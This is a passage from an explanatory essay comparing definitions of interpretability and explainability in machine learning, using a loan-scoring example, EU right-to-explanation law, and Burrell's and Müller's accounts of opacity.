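| 100 | 54.7 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 55.0 | 2.00 |

Taking the maximum over λ makes the penalty arbitrarily large for any c that misses the target, even slightly, so the solution must be a c that hits it. For this applicant, the solution is an income of 55 thousand, at a distance of 1.5 units.

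Nine years in the job would also bring the score to 2.0, since the six extra years add 0.6. That change is two units away, so the search returns the higher income instead. If the lender had counted five years in a job as one unit, the distance would be only 1.2 and the search would have returned the nine years. The explanation therefore depends on the lender's choice of scale, even when the model and the applicant stay the same.

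Removing the missed payment raises the score only to 1.9. It was correct to list the missed payment as a reason in the letter, because it lowered the score by half a point, but a clean record alone would not have been enough. The applicant would also have needed one more year in the job. The recipient therefore can't tell from a list of reasons which changes would have reversed the decision.

A counterfactual can be close to the original data without being useful. If the search could freely change the number of missed payments, it might return minus 0.2, which also gives a score of exactly 2.0. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore ask for counterfactuals that are both close and likely to occur in the real world.

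A large advantage of the method for black-box models is that a lender can run the search on a huge network even if no one can follow the network's calculations, and can then check the result exactly by feeding the changed application into the model. Methods such as LIME and SHAP, which approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, offer no such check on a single answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell illustrated their approach with law school admissions and patients' risk of diabetes. An earlier method, by David Martens and Foster Provost, looked for the words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it as pornographic.

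Each counterfactual describes only one alternative, so it may be no help to a recipient who cares about a different one. It also describes the model rather than the world. An income of 55 thousand would have changed the applicant's score, but might not have made them any more likely to repay the loan.

### Choosing among true explanations

The lender can choose to send the refused applicant a letter about income or one about years in the job, and either would be true. The choice is fairly innocent here, though an applicant told only about years in the job might turn down a better-paid position that would have got them the loan.

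A lender's choice of explanation can also hide possible discrimination. Suppose the lender adds a feature that subtracts 0.7 from the score of anyone who lives in certain districts. An applicant from one of these districts earns 50 thousand, has missed no payments and has been in the same job for six years. Income adds 2.0 and the job adds 0.6, but the district brings the total down to 1.9, and the lender refuses the loan. The lender can truthfully write either that an income of 52.5 thousand would have been enough or that the applicant would have scored 2.6 and got the loan if they lived in a district without the penalty. If the penalized districts are mostly home to one ethnic group, the second explanation might lead to a discrimination case, while the first might only lead the applicant to ask for a raise.

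Mittelstadt and colleagues warn about this kind of steering. The explainer may want to create trust while the recipient wants to know what went wrong, and a malicious explainer can choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider the risk especially acute when the explanation is meant to foster trust or understanding. Steering can also be unintentional. They cite research by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which the type of explanation people received, such as one about mechanisms or functions, influenced which features they considered important.

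Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues gave an older demonstration in "Fairwashing" (2019), a word they coined for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They started with black-box models that were trained on real data about incomes and criminal reoffending and that treated groups unequally. They then searched many short lists of if-then rules and found some that closely imitated a model's decisions but scored much better on a measure of fairness. A dishonest company could give an auditor such a list as an explanation of its model, and the rules would look considerably fairer than the model itself.

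The rule lists did not match the models perfectly, so a suspicious auditor with access to a model could compare the two and find the cases where they disagreed. The lender's letter about income, by contrast, contains no error, so its recipient can discover the problem only by asking about the district.

For this reason it helps if the recipient can reply. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose explanations that recipients can question and dispute, backed by records that an auditor can examine later. A lender who has to answer "Would I have got the loan at a different address?" must either reveal the effect of the district or lie about it. However, many applicants will not think to ask.

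### The Austrian credit case

European law now gives some people a right to an explanation. The dispute behind the leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), shows how little an explanation can convey. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but according to that score, her credit standing was very good.

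An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying the agency had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing further since the ruling. When CK challenged this, Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. This included the personal data it had used, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the mathematical formula. So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

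The administrative court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and the Court began by comparing translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word is closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant" and the Spanish to "significant", while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is intelligible. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information, which is to help people use their GDPR rights to express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. They cannot properly do so without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

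The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this right requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complicated its system is. Providing the formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. Because the agency had sent CK a favourable assessment, it must also explain how it arrived at the one that led to the refusal.

This comes close to Miller's account of everyday explanation. The Court wants an answer that is selective enough to be concise and suited to a lay reader. For a credit profile, the answer may also be contrastive, because it could be enough to state how different data would have changed the result. A company could steer the reader by choosing which differences to report, since the judgment contains no rule for making that choice. A lender could comply by sending the letter about income and leaving out the district,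 unless a court decided that the letter failed to describe the principles the lender had actually applied.

The Austrian judges also worried that a company could give false information if the recipient had no means of checking it. The expert's list would have allowed CK to check. The Court of Justice did not adopt the list, and ruled that CK could use a different part of the same right of access to check whether the personal data were correct. That check would expose a wrong date of birth, but not a misleading account of how the agency had used the date.

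The agency had also argued that trade secrets allowed it to say no more. The Court of Justice of the European Union left such disputes to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. An Austrian statute excluded access as a general rule whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide in advance how those interests balance. The Court does not decide the underlying dispute, as its press release notes, so the Austrian court still had to apply the ruling to CK.

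### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a second right to explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives this right to people affected by decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness.

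Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 could matter more to a person whose application a loan officer refused after looking at a score, because it is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, as the GDPR provisions in CK's case are. It also covers the role of the AI system in the wider procedure, which a counterfactual about income would leave out. An applicant might learn, for example, that the officer almost never overrules the score.

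The European consumer organisation BEUC wants people to be able to use these explanations as the basis for complaints. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86, which uses the same word. BEUC also asks for official guidelines that would have companies explain significant decisions without being asked, and give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one. BEUC is an advocacy group, and the judgment interprets only the GDPR, but the argument about Article 86 is reasonable because both rights are meant to help people facing a decision they may want to challenge.

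It is less clear when anyone can use Article 86. Under the original timetable, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed several parts of the Act. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It did not change the date for Article 86, so read literally the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

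However, the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense and owes nobody an explanation under Article 86. Under another amended provision, the Act generally binds operators of systems already in service before that date only if the systems undergo significant design changes afterwards. A lender that keeps its present model largely unchanged might therefore never have to explain a refusal under Article 86, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

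## Other ways of drawing the distinction

Under the definitions Mittelstadt and colleagues gave in 2019, a lender chooses how readable a model to use and, separately, what to tell the people it refuses. A refused applicant could therefore be in any of four positions, since the model may or may not be readable and the lender may or may not explain the refusal.

| | The lender explains the refusal | The lender only says "declined" |
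|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The three-weight formula is public, and the letter goes through the sum: 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4, which is less than 2.0. | The formula is public, so the applicant can do the sum without help. |
| Opaque model | A large network made the decision. The letter says that an income of 55 thousand would have been enough. | A large network made the decision, and the applicant learns nothing about it. |

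Other writers use the same two words to draw different distinctions, so two papers can seem to contradict each other even when they agree on every fact about a model.

### Passive property and active process

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) survey about 400 works in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and complain that researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model, the level at which it makes sense to a human observer. They call explainability an active one, which covers "any action or procedure taken by a model" to clarify its internal functions.

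This is close to the 2019 distinction, except that the model gives the explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues started from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear. They replaced "someone" with "a model" and added that the details must suit a certain audience. Replacing "someone" makes little difference, because they also include techniques that developers apply to a finished model from outside.

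Their two definitions of interpretability cause more trouble. Shortly after calling it a passive characteristic, they define it as the ability to explain or provide meaning in terms a human can understand, which is also the wording of *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018). Suppose a lender attaches a program to its network that writes applicants accurate letters explaining the network's decisions. The network is not interpretable in the passive sense, because it still makes no sense to an observer, but it is interpretable in the second sense, because with the program it can present its decisions in understandable terms. A paper that cites their survey for its definition could mean either.

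Rudin, who argues for readable models, distinguishes interpretable from explainable models by how people build them. She calls a model interpretable if its form is useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject, and explainable if it is a black box with a second model to explain it.

Two surveys show that usage has not settled. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, keep the contrast between a passive property and active processes when they discuss language models. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, instead use "interpretability" for how language models operate in general and "explainability" for why a model produced a specific output. They put research on internal mechanisms under interpretability and counterfactual explanations under explainability.

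The two approaches would classify some things differently, such as a short report that tells an auditor how a network's internal calculations work across all applicants. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would classify it under explainability because someone produced it to make the model clear, while Ziems and colleagues would classify it under interpretability because it is about the model's general operation. Both sides could accept every sentence in the report, so no experiment could settle this disagreement.

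### How, why and what it means

Ziems and colleagues pair interpretability with "how" and explainability with "why". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reverses the pairing. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", which can answer how a system made a decision. Interpretability is the meaning of the system's output in the context of what its designers built it to do, which can answer why the system made the decision, including what the decision means to the user. NIST is revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

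*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, also matches interpretability with "why" and explainability with "how", although it cites earlier work in which explanations are answers to "why" questions. Part of the problem is that a "why" question can be answered in more than one way. An applicant who asks why the lender refused could be told that the score was 1.4, which describes the mechanism, or that the lender considers the loan too risky, which gives the meaning of the result.

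Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a NIST report, makes the psychological case for NIST's distinction. It relies on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store several versions of the same information at once, from the exact details to a simple "gist", and prefer to decide using the least precise version that still makes a meaningful distinction. An interpretation supplies the gist and connects it to the user's goals, while an explanation describes the mechanism in detail, regardless of what those details mean to the user.

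One of Broniatowski's examples is a system that advises doctors on prescribing antibiotics for upper respiratory infections. It estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance that a patient's illness is bacterial, and advises against a prescription. An explanation would list the weight on each symptom, such as fever or a cough, and show how the weighted symptoms add up to that probability. An interpretation would be that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, that they could have unpleasant side effects, and that unnecessary use promotes resistance, which could harm other people.

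Getting the gist can take expertise. Broniatowski imagines several programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless. One is right 52.4 per cent of the time, which a computer scientist would see as essentially no better than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. Another is right only 26.7 per cent of the time. A novice might call it the worst program, but an expert would notice that reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3 per cent of the time.

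Mittelstadt and colleagues would call both messages to the doctor explanations, so this part of the disagreement is about terminology. Broniatowski also makes the factual claim that people generally prefer to decide from gists and that many users find detailed mechanisms confusing. The apartment-price experiments fit this claim fairly well, since participants who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting an inflated price.

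An interpretation still depends on someone getting the mechanism right. In another of Broniatowski's examples, an algorithm advises a landlord to reject a rental applicant, and the interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should build one. This advice is good only if the missing history lowered the applicant's score.

### Structure and scientific content

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. It defines explainability as the ability to map that understanding onto existing knowledge in the relevant field. The paper bases this distinction on the fact that a physicist may understand every term in a formula and still not know why nature follows it.

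Newton's law of gravity contains a constant, G, that sets the strength of the force. Gambhir and colleagues point out that the law would be just as interpretable if G were 1 instead of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, because its form would be the same. Explainability concerns whether the value matches anything in the world.

They also imagine a program that searches for a formula to fit gravitational data and returns this one:

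V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

Here V is the potential energy of two masses, M and m, a distance r apart, and α is a number the program fitted to the data. Anyone who knows some algebra can see that the second term matters most at short distances. But a physicist working before the 1920s would recognise only the first term, which is Newton's. That physicist could blame the extra term on the way the program measures simplicity, trust the model less, or take the term as evidence that Newton's theory is incomplete. The formula is equally interpretable in all three cases.

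The same gap exists in models that people wrote without machine learning. Cosmologists use formulas whose parameters they understand well to describe how matter is distributed in dark matter halos, but they cannot explain why the halos have that shape. Similarly, the flu model's single weight, a positive one on vaccination, is easy to read but conflicts with medical knowledge about vaccines.

Mittelstadt and colleagues have no separate term for this link to established knowledge. It overlaps with what they call justification, since people have more reason to believe a model's predictions when the model is consistent with well-tested physics.

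### An argument that every network is explainable

The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, however large they are. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation consists of something to be explained, the facts that explain it, and a process that connects the two. Whether it is an explanation depends on that connection and not on whether anyone finds it helpful.
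2. On four familiar philosophical accounts of explanation, making the facts more complex does not break the connection.
3. Complexity therefore does not make a phenomenon any less explainable.
4. The output of a neural network can be explained on all four accounts.
5. Neural networks are therefore explainable, and their complexity does not change this.
6. Understanding an explanation also depends on the person who receives it, so complexity can get in the way of understanding.
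7. What people need is interpretation, which turns an explanation into another one that is easier to understand.

The second premise is easiest to see on the account that treats an explanation as a deduction from a law of nature and some facts. A steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract iron-based metals and someone has brought a magnet close. Adding the friction of the table, the distance to the magnet and more detailed laws of motion makes the explanation harder to understand, but the conclusion still follows from the premises. The other three accounts rely respectively on statistical laws, chains of causes, and mechanisms made of parts and their activities. Erasmus and colleagues argue that making any of these explanations more complex still leaves an explanation of the same type.

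For the fourth premise, they use an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in a clinic it agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time across four categories. Someone could explain one classification by deducing it from every weight in the network, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category.

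Almost nobody could understand such a list, so it needs interpreting. Erasmus and colleagues illustrate one way to do this with a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace the full explanation of the network with the rule "the output equals the input". The new explanation covers fewer cases but is much easier to understand. Explaining one patient's classification instead of the classifier's behaviour as a whole narrows the scope in a similar way.

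The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which many people would reject. Some philosophers hold that an explanation has to suit its audience, and the Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in the Austrian credit case. Erasmus and colleagues reply that although people need an explanation to understand something, it doesn't follow that an explanation must be understood to count as one. This reply is logically sound, but it leaves the refused applicant no better off, because the applicant wants what Erasmus and colleagues call an interpretation. Their argument replaces the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability with one between accuracy and understanding, which leaves a lender with the same difficulty.

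### Explanations that unify

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Yunus Prasetya (2022) objects that the argument leaves out an important account of explanation. The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, cover the planets, the tides and the flight of a cannonball. Complexity matters on this account because a theory explains more if it covers a wider range of phenomena, and less if it needs more types of premise to do so. The patterns must also be strict about what can go into them.

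The mammogram network meets the last requirement, since each input must be a number that corresponds to part of the image. It fails the others because it covers only images of breast tissue and each of its many weights has to serve as a premise. Prasetya concludes that networks like this one are not explainable in Kitcher's sense, though he accepts that they are explainable on the other four accounts.

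Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation. They add that Kitcher's account assesses whole theories, not individual explanations, so we should look for unity in the science of AI. Researchers use the same training method to analyse many networks, and a network with the same design as the mammogram classifier can sort ordinary photographs into more than 1,000 categories. Methods of interpretation also contribute to this unity, because a technique such as approximating a network with a decision tree works on many networks.

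The point about theories is good, but the other reply is not enough to defend the original thesis that complexity does not make a phenomenon "any less explainable". If explanation comes in degrees, as Kitcher holds on Prasetya's reading, a phenomenon can become less explainable and still have an explanation. Erasmus and Brunet do agree with Prasetya that it is better to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are.

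### One letter, several verdicts

Gambhir and colleagues write that models that are explainable but not interpretable generally do not exist. But under the 2019 definitions, an opaque network is explainable but not interpretable if the lender sends an accurate letter about an income of 55 thousand.

Both claims can be true because the two words have different meanings in each. Gambhir and colleagues define explainability as a step that comes after interpretation, so nothing can be explainable without being at least partly interpretable. They also require little for partial interpretation. In one of their examples, physicists train a network to imitate a slower model. Its inner workings remain opaque, but physicists can learn something about it by feeding it noisier data or testing it under extreme conditions. Gambhir and colleagues call the network explainable if physicists understand, in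 terms of the underlying physics, where it works and where it fails.

By that standard, testing the network with an income of 55 thousand gives the lender very slight interpretability. It gives no explainability, because it does not connect the network to anything known about why people repay loans. Mittelstadt and colleagues would call the letter an explanation of an opaque model, whereas the physicists would say it slightly interprets the model without explaining it.

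The other definitions give further verdicts on the same letter:

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability or explanation | What the letter provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelstadt and colleagues | How well a person can comprehend a model or decision | Information exchanged with a stakeholder | An explanation, while the model stays opaque |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues; Hohensinner and colleagues | A passive property: how much sense the model makes to people | An active process that gives people reasons or details | Explainability |
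| Ziems and colleagues | How models operate in general | Why a model produced a specific output | Explainability |
| NIST; Broniatowski | What an output means, given the system's purpose and the user's goals | The mechanism that produced the output | Mainly interpretability |
| Gambhir and colleagues | How well someone can understand or approximate a model's workings | How well that understanding connects to knowledge of the field | Slight interpretability |
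| Erasmus and colleagues | Whether someone can turn an explanation into a more understandable one | Whether the facts account for the output, however complex they are | An interpretation |

Renaming the ways of testing a model from outside would not change how much anyone learns from them. The real question is how much such testing justifies relying on a model that nobody can follow. Testing a network on one changed application shows what it does at a single point. Physicists who test a network across many conditions learn far more, though they could still miss a range of inputs where it fails.

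Before comparing two papers, a reader should replace "interpretability" and "explainability" with each paper's own definitions and see whether the papers still disagree. It also helps to check whether the claims concern a whole model or one decision, and who is supposed to understand it. Researchers can define a word one way and measure something else, so the reader should also look at what they tested. Suppose one study finds that a lender improved interpretability by rewriting its refusal letters, and another finds no improvement when a lender cut its model from thirty features to three. The results do not conflict if the first study asked applicants what their refusals meant and the second asked clerks to predict the model's scores.

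## Burrell's three forms of opacity

The sentence that Mittelstadt and colleagues use to describe poorly interpretable models comes from Jenna Burrell, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* is about systems that classify people and messages with real consequences, such as credit scoring, fraud detection and spam filters. Burrell asked why the people affected so seldom understand the results. She found three obstacles: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. She argued that a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

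### Secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch

Opacity can be intentional. A company may hide how its classifier works to protect a trade secret, and a government may have its own reasons for secrecy. Burrell accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified, because spammers who could read a spam filter would know which words to avoid. She also discusses the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's suspicion that companies use secrecy to hide manipulation and discrimination. The remedy is disclosure, which regulators can compel if necessary. A trusted auditor could inspect the code and keep it confidential, so it wouldn't have to be made public.

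Disclosure doesn't help people who cannot read what the company discloses. Reading and writing code are specialist skills, so if the lender published the program behind its loan formula, many applicants could not find the three weights in it. Burrell calls this opacity as technical illiteracy, and she proposes education as the remedy.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects that "illiteracy" is too narrow a name for the practical limits on what people can understand. A loan officer may be able to read the formula but have only two minutes for each application, so a programming course would not help the way a shorter queue would.

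The last obstacle remains even when an expert has full access and plenty of time. Burrell describes it as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason. Each feature is one dimension, so the loan model has three and a spam filter may have thousands. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error, but it does not favour weights that correspond to the reasons a person would give. Several other causes increase the mismatch in modern networks.

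Reading the code does not resolve the mismatch, because the code contains very little of what the model has learned. A program that computes loan scores needs only a few lines of arithmetic, and any lender could use the same lines. They don't show whether a missed payment counts against an applicant. That depends on the weights, which come from the records of past loans. Burrell points out that the code and the data may each be understandable, and that the complexity arises when they interact.

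Her remedies for the mismatch are more tentative. They include keeping machine learning out of some critical decisions, building models with fewer features, and judging a classifier by its results, for instance by checking whether it discriminates. None of them lets a person fully understand a complex model already in use.

### The digit recogniser

Burrell illustrated the mismatch with two small programs. The first was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image is 8 by 8 pixels, so the input is 64 numbers. A layer of 25 hidden nodes, or neurons, sits between the input and the output. Each hidden node has one weight per pixel. Drawn as a picture, these 64 weights show which parts of the image raise or lower the node's value.

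People who explain how they recognise digits usually mention parts, such as the two loops of an 8 or the bar across the top of a 7. If the network divided the work in a similar way, one node's picture might show a loop and another's a bar. Burrell found no such human-like subtasks in the weights. When she trained the network again, it had different weights, because training starts from random values.

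That second result is less dramatic than it looks, because swapping two hidden nodes, along with all their connections, does not change the network's output for any image. The 25 nodes can be ordered in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways, so two lists of weights could look completely different and still describe the same function. Burrell's two networks may well have differed in more important ways, but one cannot tell from the weights alone. Even so, an interpretation of "node 7" in one network may be useless for the next, even if the code and data are unchanged.

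The missing subtasks concern what the network learned, and the second run concerns how it learned. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls these problems prediction opacity and learning opacity. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosopher Florian Boge made a similar distinction in 2022. A person could in theory overcome one without the other. For example, the loan formula would be just as easy to read if nobody remembered how the lender arrived at its weights.

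### The spam filter

Burrell's other program was a spam filter with 1,899 features, each of them a word. It was a linear support vector machine, a model whose training looks for the boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on either side. Once training is over, the filter works much like the loan model:

score = constant + sum of the weights of the words in the email

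A high enough score means spam. Burrell looked at how the filter handled a familiar type of fraud, often associated with Nigeria, in which a stranger offers the recipient a share of a fortune. Someone who knows this type of scam might expect the word "Nigeria" to count heavily towards spam. These are the weights she found:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| our | 0.500810 |
| click | 0.464474 |
| Nigeria | −0.001861 |

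"Nigeria" counts very slightly in an email's favour, and "our" counts against it about 270 times as strongly. Burrell then removed the mentions of money and the word "please" from a scam email, and the filter no longer classified it as spam. A human reader might still have recognised the fraud from the rest of the story.

She also considered a legitimate email from a friend. People recognise it because they know the sender and understand the message, but the filter has only the words. Suppose a friend travelling in Nigeria names the country and writes "click here for our photos". The words "our" and "click" together add 0.965 to the score, and "Nigeria" subtracts 0.002. Whether the email gets through depends on the constant and the other words in the email.

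An email provider might explain a blocked message by listing its ten most heavily weighted words. Burrell warns that a short list like this gives an understanding that is incomplete at best and falsely reassuring at worst. If the ten words add 0.3 each to the spam score and a hundred others add 0.05 each, the list accounts for 3 points and omits 5. The list could also falsely reassure someone worried about discrimination, who sees that "Nigeria" is not on it and concludes that the filter treats Nigerians fairly. The filter might still block their emails more often because of phrases common in Nigerian English.

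Burrell's edit of the scam email is in effect a counterfactual explanation, but a reader mainly learns from it how to get a scam past the filter, information that providers have good reason to keep secret.

### Too many weights and unfamiliar reasons

The spam filter is an odd example of a classifier that people cannot follow, because it is a weighted sum. Anyone with the weights can calculate each word's contribution and check the total. The filter also nearly meets Lipton's standard of decomposability, since each weight belongs to one ordinary word.

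The filter lacks a reason based on the meaning of the message. Nobody would accuse someone of fraud just for using the word "our". It may be possible to trace the word's weight to patterns in the training emails (advertisers often write about "our products", for instance), but that does not explain what is wrong with the particular message the recipient is reading.

Burrell's description of the mismatch combines two problems. The model may contain too much for a person to hold in mind, and the quantities it uses may not match human concepts. Either problem can occur without the other. A loan formula with 3,000 familiar features is too long to remember, but a loan officer would understand every item in it. A spam filter that used only the words "our", "click" and "please" would be easy to remember, but those words would give a person no reason to think that a particular email was fraudulent.

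Burrell's two programs are almost the same size. With ten outputs, one for each digit, the network has 64 × 25 + 25 × 10 = 1,850 connection weights, compared with 1,899 weights in the spam filter. Nobody could keep either set in mind, but the network is harder to comprehend for reasons unrelated to its size. A single number describes what "click" adds to any email's spam score, whereas no single number describes what one pixel contributes to the recognition of a 7, because the effect depends on the other pixels.

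The two problems also need different solutions. Removing features makes a model shorter but does not make the remaining features more meaningful. Later summaries of Burrell sometimes omit this distinction. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, for example, lists her third source of opacity as "scale and complexity", which describes the excess of weights better than the lack of familiar reasons.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* goes further than Burrell, claiming that nearly all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle, at least in core aspects of their training and functioning. The spam filter's functioning is a counterexample. Even if a developer trained it on a billion emails, it would still have 1,899 weights, and each word's contribution could be calculated exactly.

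Burrell's programs are teaching examples that illustrate her thesis but do not prove it. Drawing the weights of 25 nodes revealed no familiar subtasks, but another method might have found some, and another network might have had nodes that detected loops and bars. A general claim about machine learning would need evidence from many models. The examples do support the narrower conclusion that a skilled reader can have all the code and weights and still lack the kind of reason people normally give each other.

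### The sentence in the 2019 definition

Mittelstadt and colleagues borrowed the sentence about recipients who seldom have "any concrete sense of how or why" a classification came about from Burrell's introduction. It comes before she separates the three forms of opacity, and it covers all of them. It is true of an applicant who cannot see the loan formula, of one who has the code but cannot read it, and of one whose application went through a huge network. If the sentence defines a poorly interpretable model, then the three-weight formula is poorly interpretable whenever the lender keeps it secret. The lender could make it highly interpretable by posting it on a website, without changing any of the weights.

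That is awkward for anyone who thinks of interpretability as a property of the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues could reply that they say only that poorly interpretable models are opaque, which allows for opaque models that are interpretable. Their introduction also describes functions with "millions of interdependent values", which suggests that they had complexity in mind, and this is probably the fairest reading. But on that reading the quotation does little to clarify the definition, because it applies equally well to models that are merely secret.

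The difficulty goes away if the definition specifies what the person has access to. The loan formula is easy for an applicant to understand, but only if they have a copy. A regulator that orders a lender to make its model "more interpretable" should likewise say whether it wants the model disclosed or simplified. Otherwise, one lender might comply by publishing a formula and another by replacing its network with a simpler model.

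### Müller's shallow, standard and deep opacity

The philosopher Vincent Müller quotes the same sentence from Burrell but reads it more narrowly. In *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), he treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and distinguishes cases by who lacks the knowledge and whether they could ever get it.

In shallow opacity, the people affected do not know how a system reached its output, but the institution that uses it could find out. A bank may tell a customer only that "the system has decided". Müller sees shallow opacity as a matter of power and thinks Burrell's sentence describes only this special case. In standard opacity, the experts do not know either, as with many neural networks. In deep opacity, even the best experts cannot possibly know.

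His criticism is partly fair. In her sentence, Burrell takes the viewpoint of the person who receives the output, so she does not mention the expert's difficulties. But the sentence is not limited to shallow opacity, since the customer would be just as ignorant if the bank's own analysts were baffled. The rest of her article is largely about what experts cannot follow.

The two typologies overlap without matching exactly:

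| Case | Burrell | Müller |
|---|---|---|
| The lender keeps its three-weight formula secret. | Secrecy | Shallow |
| The lender publishes the code, but the applicant cannot read it. | Technical illiteracy | Shallow, though the lender has already disclosed everything |
| The lender publishes a large network that its own analysts cannot follow. | Mismatch | Standard |
| The analysts cannot tell what someone might one day learn about applicants from the lender's data. | Not covered | Deep |

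Technical illiteracy fits Müller's scheme poorly. He describes shallow opacity as the result of a decision by the party in power, but an applicant who cannot read code won't understand the system even if the lender discloses everything. Burrell's division is more useful for choosing a remedy because it distinguishes a lender that won't explain from an applicant who needs help understanding.

Müller also quotes a definition by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, on which a process is opaque to someone who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of its justification. Secrecy prevents access, and a model with too many weights can't be surveyed. Neither phrase quite covers the spam filter, since a patient person can both obtain and survey its 1,899 weights. Müller's own view of why opacity matters fits the filter better. He argues that people who ask why a bank turned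 them down want reasons that could justify the decision, not merely its causes. The weight on "our" is a cause of the filter's output, but it hardly justifies calling someone a fraudster.

Deep opacity is a different type of problem because it concerns what data might reveal. Müller introduces it to show why privacy is difficult to protect. Suppose the lender removes the names from its loan records and asks an analyst whether anyone could still identify the borrowers. The analyst can test existing methods, but cannot rule out that someone will later identify a borrower by using a new method or combining the records with a new dataset. Müller notes that people have released many databases they considered safe, and that others then found clever ways to identify the individuals in them. An applicant who consents to the use of their data therefore cannot know everything they are agreeing to.

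The remedies also differ. Müller recommends collecting no more data than necessary and adding random noise to it. In one version, each respondent tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random. If a lender asked 1,000 people in this way whether they had ever missed a payment, about 500 would answer at random, and about 250 of those would say yes. If 350 people said yes in total, about 100 of the 500 truthful answers would be yes, which suggests that 20 per cent have missed a payment. The lender can estimate the overall rate but cannot tell whether any particular yes is true.

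This protects the respondents, but it would not help a refused applicant understand a loan decision. Deep opacity is more relevant to privacy and consent than to understanding models, and a system can have it even if its model is as simple as the loan formula.

### Secrecy among AI companies today

Secrecy should be the easiest of Burrell's obstacles to remove, but by at least one measure it has become more common among the largest AI developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. "Transparency" here means disclosure by a company, not understanding of a mechanism, as it does for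 Lipton.

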